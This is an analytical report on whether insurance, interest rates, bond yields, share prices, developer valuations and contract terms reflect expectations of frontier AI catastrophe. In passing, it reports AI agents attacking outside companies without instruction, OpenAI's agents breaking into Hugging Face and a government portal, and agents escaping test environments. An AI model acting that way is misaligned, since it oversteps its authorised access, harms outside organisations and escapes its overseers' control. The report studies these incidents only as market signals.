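There is no usable series of prices for frontier AI risk. Dedicated policies are too new and too private to provide one, and cyber insurance rates reflect ransomware, privacy lawsuits and the supply of capital as well as AI.

The lack of a price doesn't show whether insurers think the risk is high or low. Lockton doubts that there is yet a widespread need for AI policies, while Testudo says developers want billions of dollars of cover and can't get it. Both could be right, because an ordinary company may already have silent cover at no extra cost and so have little reason to buy a separate policy, while a frontier developer needs far more cover than insurers will sell. Insurers may limit that cover because they think a loss is likely, because they can't estimate the odds, or because they couldn't survive a single very large claim.

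Better data would help insurers estimate the odds of AI losses. In a study summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, the insurance economist Martin Eling found that reported AI incidents and lawsuits had grown by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year, depending on the database. He warns against treating those rates as estimates of insured losses, since they also reflect wider use of AI and changes in reporting. In its September paper, CSIS recommends an incident database, which could give insurers a firmer basis for their prices. The database is one of four government measures that CSIS hopes will develop an AI insurance market and so speed up the adoption of AI. It would help less with pricing catastrophic risks, because there are no past catastrophes to record.

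In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the American government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would produce figures without past cases, and researchers could compare the estimates from year to year. But an insurer that doesn't have to sell at the price it gives loses nothing if that price is wrong.

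A mutual insurer is owned by its customers, so they would lose money if the estimates of risk were too low. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual for frontier AI companies, whose members would enforce safety standards and review one another's incidents. Dattani also works for AIUC. If the mutual charged riskier members more, its premiums would reflect the judgment of the companies that know most about the models, but only for losses up to the limit they agreed to share.

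## Do interest rates reflect expectations of an AI catastrophe?

Interest rates might reflect losses above an insurance policy's limit, which the policy's premium doesn't reflect. People who think humanity may not survive have less reason to save. If they saved less, borrowers would compete for a smaller pool of savings, and interest rates would rise.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term interest rates should be high if investors expect AI to cause extinction or to make everyone much richer, because people who expect to die or become rich soon have little reason to save. The paper defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

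The argument is about real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. Investors can observe them in the yields on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the United States, these bonds are called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS).

### From extinction risk to an interest rate

Suppose a saver would lend $100 for a year at no interest if repayment were certain. If there is a 1% chance that humanity will be extinct by then, the saver will want $101.01, because a 99% chance of receiving $101.01 is worth $100. A 1% annual extinction risk therefore adds about one percentage point to the interest rate. At very high risks, the interest rate rises faster than the risk. In the blog post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues imagine a 50% chance of extinction next year, which would make borrowing worthwhile at any rate below 100%.

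Interest rates can reflect fears of extinction even though nobody could collect a payoff afterward, because the effect only requires people who fear extinction to spend more and save less now.

The rate also depends on people's impatience, on how much richer they expect to become, and on how unsure they are about it, since uncertain people save as a precaution. Put together:

r ≈ ρ + h + γg − ½γ²σ²

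Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, h is the annual chance of extinction, g is expected annual growth in consumption, and σ is the uncertainty about that growth, measured as a standard deviation. γ is people's aversion to unequal consumption. If someone becomes twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1 and a quarter as much when γ is 2. The paper includes extinction risk in its term for impatience, but separating them makes the effect of each easier to see.

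Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2%, and there is no extinction risk or uncertainty. Then the real rate is 3%. A 1% annual chance of extinction would raise it to 4%, but so would an increase in expected growth from 2% to 3%. Someone who saw only the interest rate couldn't tell which had happened. Growth of 30% a year, the paper's benchmark for transformative AI that goes well, would raise the rate to 31%.

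Uncertainty can offset both effects. If γ is 2 and σ is ten percentage points, the last term lowers the rate by two percentage points, which is enough to cancel the effect of a 2% annual chance of extinction.

### How large an effect to expect

The blog post uses forecasts about AI to predict interest rates. It assumes a 2% annual chance of transformative AI until 2030, rising in steps to 4% after 2036. It also assumes that, if the technology arrives, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. With these assumptions, the model gives a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI is impossible.

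In Chow and colleagues' model, fear of extinction has little effect on interest rates. Raising the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% moves the rate from 5.8% to 6.3%. The prospect of transformative AI discourages saving whether or not people expect to survive it, so the rate depends mainly on how soon they expect the technology to arrive and hardly at all on whether they expect it to be safe.

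Even if investors took extinction risk seriously, its effect alone on interest rates would be easy to miss. A 10% chance of extinction over 30 years, spread evenly, is about 0.35% a year, so it would add about a third of a percentage point to the 30-year rate. By comparison, American long-term real rates rose by around two percentage points during 2022, which the blog post attributes mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

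Only forecasts that transformative AI will arrive very soon would have a noticeable effect on interest rates. In the same model, a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years adds 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and a 50% chance within five years adds 13.

### Do real rates follow growth and fear of death?

Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth using professional forecasts of growth and inflation over ten years from 89 countries. Where forecasters expected annual consumption growth to be one percentage point higher, real rates on inflation-linked bonds were about 0.65 points higher. The researchers put more trust in comparisons of how forecasts and rates changed over time, because the level of real rates is hard to measure. Those comparisons give estimates from about 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53.

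Real interest rates are linked to expected growth, but only loosely. In the comparisons of changes, expected growth accounted for at most 10% of the variation in real rates. To avoid outliers, the main analysis also excludes cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, though most results hold when they are included. The evidence therefore comes largely from changes far smaller than the one transformative AI would bring.

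There is almost no direct evidence on whether extinction risk affects interest rates. The existing evidence is about how individuals respond to changes in how long they expect to live. After a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

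A population that fears extinction may not behave like individuals who expect to die young. Someone who expects to die young may still save for their children, whereas extinction would leave no heirs, so fear of it could reduce saving even more. But some people may plan only for the futures in which they survive, since their savings would be useless in the others. They would save as much as before, and interest rates would not reflect the extinction risk.

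### Distant AI or mistaken markets?

The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and no real rate in the data behind the blog post had exceeded 5%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is probably decades away or markets are badly wrong about it. They estimated that if markets are wrong, about $1 trillion is at stake in American government bonds alone, because rates would rise and bond prices would fall when investors noticed their mistake.

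Rates have been higher since then. Long-term Treasury yields averaged around 4.25% during the model releases of 2023 and 2024, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026). Subtracting the Federal Reserve's 2% inflation target leaves a real rate of a little over 2%. Borrowing costs rose again in 2026, and a Reuters columnist offered several reasons unrelated to an AI catastrophe. Goldman Sachs expected $7.6 trillion of investment in AI over five years, investors hoped for a long rise in productivity, and an oil shock linked to Iran had pushed up inflation.

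Governments and data-centre builders compete for the same savings. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron cite official projections that American public debt will grow from 100% of annual output to 172% by 2055. A two-point rise in the long-term real rate could mean that investors expect a 2% annual chance of extinction or, if γ is 1, growth two percentage points higher. It could also mean only that they want a higher return for financing more data centres and government deficits.

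A low interest rate is more informative than a high one because it is evidence against both extremely fast growth and imminent extinction. In March 2026, Halperin discussed why rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), so rates had evidently not risen enough by then to settle the matter.

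Transformative AI may be distant, or markets may be mistaken, but it is also possible that real interest rates are a poor gauge of what investors expect from AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not a single thing. The 2023 paper concedes a related point. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar might stay valuable however rich they become, and they would go on saving. The same could happen if people care only about how much they have compared with others, and AI enriches everyone equally. In both cases, expected growth would no longer affect real rates but extinction risk still would, so a high rate would be better evidence that investors fear extinction than it is in the basic model.

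The gains from AI could also go to a small group, leaving everyone else with good reason to save. Chow and colleagues reply that rich investors have the most influence on asset prices, so interest rates would mostly reflect the plans of people who expect to gain. They also doubt that an economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting most people.

Competition for wealth could raise interest rates even if nobody fears extinction. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to take over paid work and the income to go to whoever controls the AI. Households that are richer when the technology arrives control more of it, which gives people a reason to accumulate wealth even at lower returns from productive capital. When control is proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates in the model rise to between 10% and 16%,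 compared with about 3% without the competition. If this model is right, the absence of double-digit rates is stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon, but a rise in rates would be weaker evidence that they fear it.

### Bond yields around model releases

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so movements around dated news are easier to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 dates on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. The sample runs from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to December 2025.

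Yields fell around the releases, on average by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began two to three weeks (10 to 15 trading days) before the release. Andrews and Farboodi think information may have leaked, since developers give some outsiders early access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. Yields usually began to fall earlier than that, so early access may not explain all of the movement.

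The study measures each movement over two windows, covering 15 and 30 trading days on either side of the release. Because many windows overlap, a regression estimates each release's contribution by assuming that the effects of overlapping releases add up. Two tests check whether the falls could be due to chance. The permutation test compares them with movements around randomly drawn placebo dates. The time-shift test keeps the real release dates and shifts the bond data backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. This test allows for laboratories rushing out models in response to a rival's release, but it requires 199 days of later data, so it excludes releases after 7 July 2025.

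Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by what they seemed to reveal about progress. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus predict when the first general AI system will be announced. Their median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13.

Each p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a movement at least as large as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields and the test's assumptions hold. Researchers commonly call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-values in the table are already corrected for testing many bonds at once.

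| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that shortened forecasts | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that lengthened forecasts | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence for all 30 releases together is modest. Testing two windows gives two chances of a lucky result, which, according to the paper, can be corrected for by doubling the smaller p-value. Under the permutation test, the corrected p-value is 0.078 for all the releases and 0.014 for the 17 that shortened forecasts. In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when the forecast moved further towards the present (p = 0.003), but this link was indistinguishable from chance in the longer window (p = 0.441).

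The falls in yields are similar when any one release date is left out. That includes 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which could itself have moved yields. Leaving out some combinations of two or three dates makes the falls around the 17 releases statistically insignificant. The falls at longer maturities remain significant after adjustment for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

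Share prices hardly responded to the releases. The S&P 500 index of large American companies and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia moved much as they did around placebo dates, except for brief periods early in the window. This would be surprising if the releases changed what investors believed about AI, but a share price combines expected profits with the interest rate investors use to value them, which is why Andrews and Farboodi focused on bonds. Shares are also more volatile than bonds, so 30 dates could easily be too few to detect an effect.

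### The wrong direction for fear of extinction

In the equation, growing fear of extinction raises yields, but yields fell. The simplest reading is that new models made investors less afraid of extinction, and the study is not evidence that the models made them more afraid.

Andrews and Farboodi translate the fall in yields into changes in belief, using only the part of inflation-linked bond yields that covers the years after the tenth. This part fell by an average of 0.098 percentage points per release. If expected growth didn't change, the perceived annual chance of an extreme outcome must have fallen by 0.098 points. If that chance didn't change and γ is 2, expected annual growth must have fallen by 0.049 points, because the equation multiplies growth by γ. These are alternative explanations of the same fall in yields, so the two figures can't be added together.

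Many other combinations of changes in expected growth and in the chance of an extreme outcome would produce the same overall drop in the rate. If a release made investors expect 0.1 percentage points more growth a year, that alone would raise the rate by 0.2 points. The chance of an extreme outcome would then have to fall by 0.298 points for the overall drop to be the same.

The "extreme outcome" could be extinction or an economy so rich that nobody needs money. Even if this term accounted for the whole movement, we wouldn't know which of the two investors had come to think less likely.

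Changes in uncertainty seem to have played little part. In the model, uncertainty about long-run growth builds up over time, so greater uncertainty would lower yields most on the longest bonds. Andrews and Farboodi found almost no such pattern.

The implied changes in belief are hard to accept when added up. Over 30 releases, the annual chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points, so it must have been at least 2.93% at the start. An annual chance of 2.93% compounds to nearly 60% over 30 years. It also fits badly with the real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022, since the other terms in the equation would have had to add up to about minus 1.3%. The growth reading implies that investors cut their forecast of annual growth by 1.47 points during an AI boom, which is scarcely easier to accept. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and consider the model's assumptions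 implausible.

A separate test checks whether changes in the chance of an extreme outcome could be the full explanation. It compares an ordinary Treasury bond, which pays a fixed number of dollars, with an inflation-linked bond that pays on the same date. If their ten-year yields are 4% and 2%, a promise of $100 in ten years costs about $67.60 on the ordinary bond and $82.00 on the linked one, a ratio of 0.82. A higher chance of extinction leaves this ratio unchanged, as it does for any two assets that pay on the same date. If investors expect less inflation, only the ordinary bond gains value, so the ratio rises.

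Around the releases, the ratio rose for bonds of nine years or more, and the evidence of a rise was stronger at longer maturities. A change in the chance of extinction therefore can't be the only thing that moved yields, though it may have contributed. The rise suggests that investors also came to expect less inflation in the long run.

The observed fall in interest rates is, however, compatible with growing fear of a disaster that most people would survive, since such fear can make safe bonds more valuable. The study doesn't show that this fear caused the fall, because the Metaculus forecasts it uses measure how fast AI is advancing, not how dangerous it is.

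### Other explanations for the fall

Björkegren questions whether AI progress in general lowers yields. Nearly all the models in the original study were closed, meaning their developers keep control of them. He added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases. Yields fell by about ten basis points around the closed releases and rose by about ten around the open ones. The effect was close to zero when he pooled both types.

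Yields rose around releases of open-weight models and fell around releases of closed ones, and fear of catastrophe is one possible explanation. Critics of open-weight models warn that users can remove their safeguards and developers can't recall them, so a release could make investors more afraid of extinction and raise yields. But open models also spread the benefits of AI more widely, and companies may borrow to build systems around them, which would also raise yields. Björkegren doesn't choose between these explanations, and he notes that the rise around open releases is harder to distinguish from the general trend than the fall around closed ones.

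He also found no meaningful difference between releases that shortened Metaculus forecasts and those that lengthened them, which weakens the most persuasive part of Andrews and Farboodi's case. The two studies cover different models and periods. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, which develop open-weight models, yields still fell around the releases that shortened forecasts, but the evidence was weaker.

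Kung and colleagues agree that yields fell but argue that investors were responding to good news about public finances. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises with it, while most government spending doesn't. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, federal revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth would have the opposite effect and make the government better able to pay its debts, so investors would accept a lower yield.

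In their calculation, an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth raises the value of American government debt by $1.3 trillion. They put the resulting fall in yields at about 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. Around the 17 releases in an earlier version of the Andrews and Farboodi study, the ten-year yield fell by nine basis points over 15 days. Using the 70-basis-point figure, investors would have had to raise their forecast of annual productivity growth by only about 0.013 percentage points per release to explain that fall. This is a much smaller change of belief than the basic model requires, and one would expect good news about AI to raise growth forecasts.

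The account depends on Congress saving the extra revenue instead of cutting taxes, as Kung and colleagues acknowledge. Andrews and Farboodi also looked for signs that government debt had become safer and found few. The price of insurance against an American default barely moved, apart from a brief period early in the window. The gap between government and company bond yields didn't widen around the releases that shortened forecasts, as it should have if government bonds had become safer compared with company bonds. This evidence isn't decisive, because AI could have made company bonds safer at the same time.

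Falling yields could instead reflect who gains from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a newer model by Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the real return on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares grows from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this happens because AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may own few shares and expect lower wages, so they save more even as the economy booms.

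That contradicts the earlier claim that rich investors would dominate the interest rate. The disagreement is about whether the price of safe bonds is set by the winners, who would want to save less, or by workers who fear for their income. One economist has therefore published two reasonable models of the period before AI takes over most work, one in which interest rates soar and another in which they fall. Andrews and Farboodi also describe a possibility proposed by the economist Ricardo Caballero, in which even the winners push rates down because wealthy households save a large share of what they gain.

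None of these accounts easily explains why yields fell after releases that suggested faster progress but didn't rise after those that suggested slower progress. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the "slower" releases weren't really bad news about AI progress. Around both groups of releases, forecasters on a different Metaculus question became more confident, on average, that AI would match human intelligence before 2040. The increase was 1.3 percentage points for the 17 "faster" releases and 0.5 points for the 13 "slower" ones.

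### The missing events of 2026

The sample ends with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, before the Mythos Preview results and the models that followed. It therefore can't show how bond investors reacted once they knew that AI agents had attacked outside companies without being told to.

Studying disclosures of such incidents, starting with OpenAI's admission of 21 July 2026, would test for fear more directly than studying model releases. Researchers using the time-shift test will have to wait until about May 2027 for enough later data, and they will have far fewer dates than the 30 in the existing study. A one-percentage-point rise in the perceived chance of extinction over the next 30 years would also move the 30-year yield by only three or four basis points.

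## Do share prices and investment in AI companies reflect the risk?

Comparing the returns on different companies' shares might show which AI dangers worry investors. If a danger threatens many companies at once, investors should pay less for the most exposed shares, which would then earn a higher return on average. A danger to a single company needn't have this effect, because investors can protect themselves by owning shares in many companies.

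### Which AI risks earn investors a higher return

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) looked for such returns using the 387,051 articles that *The Wall Street Journal* published from 2016 to 2025. Of these, 7,787 contained both a term for AI and a term for risk. Their share of the newspaper's output rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025.

A program that groups words that often appear together found 18 topics in these articles. Shen reviewed 20 leading articles on each topic and kept the 14 topics for which at least five discussed harm from AI. Another program compared the topics with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts AI risks into seven domains. Only four domains matched any topic: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. For each of these, Shen measured the daily amount of news, removed the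 part that the previous day's news predicted, and estimated how closely each American share followed the remainder.

Only the misinformation measure reliably predicted returns. An investor who bought the shares that rose most with this news and bet against those that fell most would have earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month, after adjusting for known patterns in share returns such as the effect of company size. In a separate test, the return per unit of exposure was significant in all 30 versions.

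But the "misinformation" measure is misleadingly named. It drew on a single topic, mainly elections, government policy and AI regulation, and peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen concludes that a surge in this news usually meant AI policy was becoming clearer. Shares that do well on such news would do badly when policy is uncertain, so investors would want a higher return for holding them. On this reading, investors were earning that extra return for bearing uncertainty about regulation rather than danger from AI.

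Even the link with policy is somewhat fragile. Before the adjustment, the return was 0.43% a month, indistinguishable from chance. Of 75 versions of the adjusted return, 24 were significant, 14 of them only at the looser 10% threshold. The gap in exposure between the two groups of shares also shrank to about 5% of its original size in the month after Shen formed them, so an investor who bought shares for their exposure to this news would have got very little of it.

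Shen could not test frontier AI risk, because none of the 14 topics matched the domain for AI system safety and failures. The study tested malicious use and found no reliable effect on returns, but that measure combined AI-made political content, autonomous weapons and drone warfare. News about drones might help weapons makers and hurt other companies, and these effects could offset each other in the overall result. The data also end before the first reports about Mythos.

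### Reactions to more capable models

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* reports that the most AI-exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7% over five days around releases from leading developers. After adjustment for known patterns in returns, the gap was 0.9% and only weakly significant. These figures measure differences between companies, while Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 as a whole barely responded to model releases.

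The Mythos leak in March 2026 is a more useful test because the reports stressed the model's dangers. Different fears should affect different companies, as the table shows.

| What investors fear | Security companies | Other software companies | Banks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More attacks | Rise if demand grows, fall if their products fail | Fall if their code has many flaws | Fall |
| Business lost to AI | Fall | Fall | Little change |
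| Something unrelated to AI | Move with the market | Move with the market | Move with the market |

On 27 March, after *Fortune* reported on draft documents that Anthropic had left unsecured online, CrowdStrike was down 5.4%, Palo Alto 5.5% and Tenable 8.3% by mid-morning in New York (ShareCompare, 2026). *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6% on Claude Mythos poses major risks* (Nath, 2026) reported that a fund holding shares in many security companies fell 4.5%. The S&P 500 fell about 1%, according to *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak* (ThreatCluster, 2026). If the fund normally moves 1.25 times as much as the market, it fell about 3.25 percentage points more than the market's fall would predict.

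Security shares had fallen even further in February, when the news was about a product rather than a danger. They began falling within minutes of Anthropic announcing its code scanner on 20 February, and by the 24th CrowdStrike had lost nearly 17%, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026) reports that Netskope and Tenable fell 12% on the 23rd alone. Weak results also hurt Palo Alto's shares that week.

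Shares in other software companies fell too. Atlassian, Datadog, Intuit and Workday lost between 4.6% and 10% in the week of the announcement, mostly on the day itself, according to Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare*. A code scanner doesn't compete with Intuit's tax software, so investors were probably worried that AI would replace software more generally.

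The March falls seem to reflect the same worry on a smaller scale. Digital Today attributed them to concern that AI companies would take customers from security companies. Analysts at the investment bank Stephens disagreed, saying that Mythos might increase threats rather than reduce the need for security, according to Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*. If most investors had agreed with Stephens, security shares would probably have risen. Fear of attacks may still have contributed to the falls, because a security company could lose customers if an AI gets past its products.

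CrowdStrike and Palo Alto were also among the companies that received the model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studies the effects of this early access, which Anthropic called Project Glasswing. The launch partners were already using the model in March, but Anthropic didn't announce the project until 7 April. Investors who sold on the leak may therefore have been selling shares in companies that would benefit from the model.

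The companies with access then disclosed more than twice as many flaws relative to Chinese and Russian technology companies without it. Mosk finds no evidence that publishing more flaws helped attackers. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing companies' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that share then fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese companies. The study shows that a model with dangerous abilities can benefit some companies, even in security alone, though not whether customers installed the fixes, and companies outside the project may have fared worse.

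Bank shares would be a better test of whether investors feared attacks, because Mythos could help criminals steal from banks but couldn't replace the banks themselves. In April the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, warned the heads of the largest American banks about the model, and the governor of the Bank of England said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open". If investors shared this concern, bank shares should have fallen relative to the market when investors learned of the warnings, and shares in JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, should have fallen less than those of other banks. A researcher would have to allow for the first-quarter results that large American banks usually publish in mid-April.

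Turbulent markets make all these comparisons less reliable. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) show that standard event studies can give badly biased results in volatile periods, particularly when they measure returns over a long time. They propose comparing each company with a weighted mix of others whose share prices had previously moved in the same way. A fall within minutes of a headline may also reflect fewer independent judgments than there were trades. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) warns that institutions using similar AI models and data could respond alike to the same signal.

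### What the developers are worth

In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. The public then learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and entered an Australian government portal. In late September Reuters, citing Bloomberg News, reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, 64% higher than in March. The higher valuation was OpenAI's target, and investors had not put in money at that price.

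The rise doesn't show that investors ignored the incidents, because expected profits may have grown enough to outweigh the added risk. Suppose investors want a 10% return and come to believe that OpenAI has an extra 1% chance each year of losing all its value. The added risk alone would reduce its value by about 9%. If they also raised their profit forecasts by 81%, its value would still rise from $852 billion to about $1.4 trillion.

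The incidents may even have helped raise those forecasts. An agent that can break into a well-defended company without instructions is dangerous, but that skill could also be valuable to customers who want to test their own defences.

High valuations are also compatible with a large risk to other people. Because of limited liability, OpenAI's shareholders would lose at most their investment whether a disaster cost $2 trillion or $20 trillion, so the prospect of the larger disaster wouldn't make the shares worth any less today. A higher valuation gives shareholders more to lose, and so more reason to want the company to be careful. But it wouldn't do much to compensate victims, because most of the company's value comes from expected future profits, which a disaster could wipe out.

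A private company's valuation is also a poor measure of average opinion. Investors who think its shares are too expensive can decline to buy them but usually can't bet against them, so a few optimists with enough money can set the price. Investors worried about risk may also accept a high valuation in return for better terms, such as a right to get their money back before other shareholders if the company is sold. The published valuation could therefore rise while concern about risk grows.

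### What spending on data centres implies

Spending on data centres is another sign of what companies expect from AI. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that combined capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. They expect it to reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027.

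They then ask how much more productive the AI sector must have become for this spending to break even. They assume that equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that spending in 2022 only replaced what had worn out. The companies therefore started with $155 billion ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion of equipment. In the model, the amount of equipment they want rises in line with productivity, so the required increase is:

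productivity multiple = (total spending ÷ initial equipment + 1 − δ) ÷ (1 + 3δ)

Here δ = 0.25 is the yearly loss of value, and total spending is the $2,452 billion for 2024 to 2027. The terms with δ allow for equipment that wears out during those four years. The result is about 2.7, so the AI sector must become about 2.7 times as productive as before.

That increase alone would add about 5% to American output by 2030. One more jump of the same size would bring the total to 20%, and two more would bring it to 58%. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump in each of two years, but they chose that figure to represent maximum uncertainty rather than estimating it from spending.

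Companies may be spending too much because of a bubble, or because each hopes to win a race that only a few can win. Wachter and Wachter allow for a race by repeating the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The required multiple then ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Large increases are still necessary, but the calculation can't show whether managers are right to expect them.

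It also doesn't show whether managers think AI is dangerous. The part of the model covering interest rates and share returns includes a 3.6% chance each year of an economic disaster that cuts consumption by 15%, but these disasters are unrelated to AI.

In any case, managers in this model who feared a catastrophe would build almost as many data centres as those who didn't. The paper assumes a 15% required return and equipment that loses 25% of its value each year. By a rough calculation, a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that destroys everything would make managers want about 4% less equipment, whereas the rise in productivity makes them want 2.7 times as much. The fear has little effect because equipment that wears out quickly can pay for itself while the total chance of a catastrophe is still low.

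### AI shares as protection against AI

High share prices could also reflect fear of AI. In Chen's model, investors buy AI shares in case a sudden advance takes away part of their income. When the advance comes, dividends from AI companies rise to 3.2 times their previous level, compared with 1.2 times for other companies. Investors' consumption falls by a quarter, which, under the model's assumptions about risk aversion, makes an extra dollar worth about three times as much to them as before.

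With a 1% annual chance of such an advance, AI shares in the model cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. If one in five of these advances caused human extinction, the ratios would fall to 20.5 and 12.0. An investor who feared both lost income and extinction might therefore pay about as much for AI shares as one who feared neither.

An asset that works as insurance should earn a low average return, because investors accept less in exchange for protection. But *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* finds that the companies most exposed to AI use outperformed the least exposed by about 0.6% a week between January 2024 and April 2026. The gap was still 0.34% a week when weeks with frontier releases were excluded. This doesn't rule out Chen's explanation, because growing demand for protection would push prices up and produce high returns for a while.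 But growing optimism about AI profits would have the same effect.

Stock market listings by AI developers could help test the hedging explanation. In Chen's model, AI shares are expensive partly because ordinary investors can't buy founders' stakes and other private shares. If hedging supports the share prices of listed AI companies, those prices should fall when Anthropic's shares become available as an alternative. But they might also fall because investors sell their existing AI shares to raise money for Anthropic's, so a drop alone wouldn't confirm the explanation.

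Even if Chen's explanation is right, it mainly concerns people who lose income while AI works as its owners intended. It would be evidence that investors fear for their livelihoods, but not that they expect AI-assisted attacks or loss of control.

### Warnings to investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing their business and its main risks. Anthropic's warning that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident is an unusually direct reference to frontier AI risk. The passages from earlier annual reports that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read didn't mention dangerous AI capabilities. Anthropic's warning isn't boilerplate in the strict sense, because a supermarket that uses a chatbot, for example, couldn't honestly copy it.

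But Anthropic may have included the warning mainly to limit its liability, and an extra warning does a company little harm if its competitors publish similar ones. So a developer that put the annual chance of catastrophe at 0.001% might use the same words as one that put it at 5%.

A prospectus is also meant to sell shares. Wachter and Wachter report that SpaceX's May 2026 filing put the potential market for AI at $26.5 trillion, of which $22.7 trillion came from an estimate of the entire digital economy. They treat the total as a ceiling rather than a forecast. A warning about powerful AI can likewise help sell shares if it persuades investors that the product will be powerful.

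Changes in the wording can be informative, though not always about expectations. American courts have let investors sue companies that described a data breach as something that might happen when it already had. A developer whose agents have escaped from a test therefore has a legal reason to replace "could escape" with "have escaped". That change would tell investors about a past event, so it would be reactive even if they had not heard of the escape before.

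Investors would learn more from numbers than from general warnings. A developer could report how often its agents left their test environments each quarter, how many of those cases affected outsiders, and how much money it has set aside for claims. Investors could compare the figures over time and sue if they were false. California's complaint against OpenAI suggests that the company already counts some of these cases.

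## Have contract terms and hiring changed ahead of harm?

Contract terms can cost one side a lot of money, unlike warnings to investors, which cost a developer little. Businesses that buy access to frontier models usually accept the developer's standard commercial terms, which help determine who pays when something goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have published dated versions of their terms, so outsiders can check which losses each developer agreed to bear and when it agreed to bear them.

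### Limits on what developers owe

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) limited what a customer could recover to the amount it had paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months, except in cases of gross negligence or deliberate misconduct by OpenAI. If a company paid $200,000 a year for a model that wiped its main database, and rebuilding the database cost $50 million, the company could recover at most $200,000, or 0.4% of its loss.

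In May 2025 OpenAI kept the 12-month limit but stopped applying it to indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, found the same exceptions in 2026. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) set a similar limit in January 2024, and Anthropic kept it in the May 2024 and current versions.

The developers wrote these liability limits years before the break-ins of July 2026, but hardly changed them as their products went from chatbots to agents that can attack a company. Software sellers commonly limit their liability for ordinary faults, so the developers would probably have written much the same clause if they had never considered frontier AI risk.

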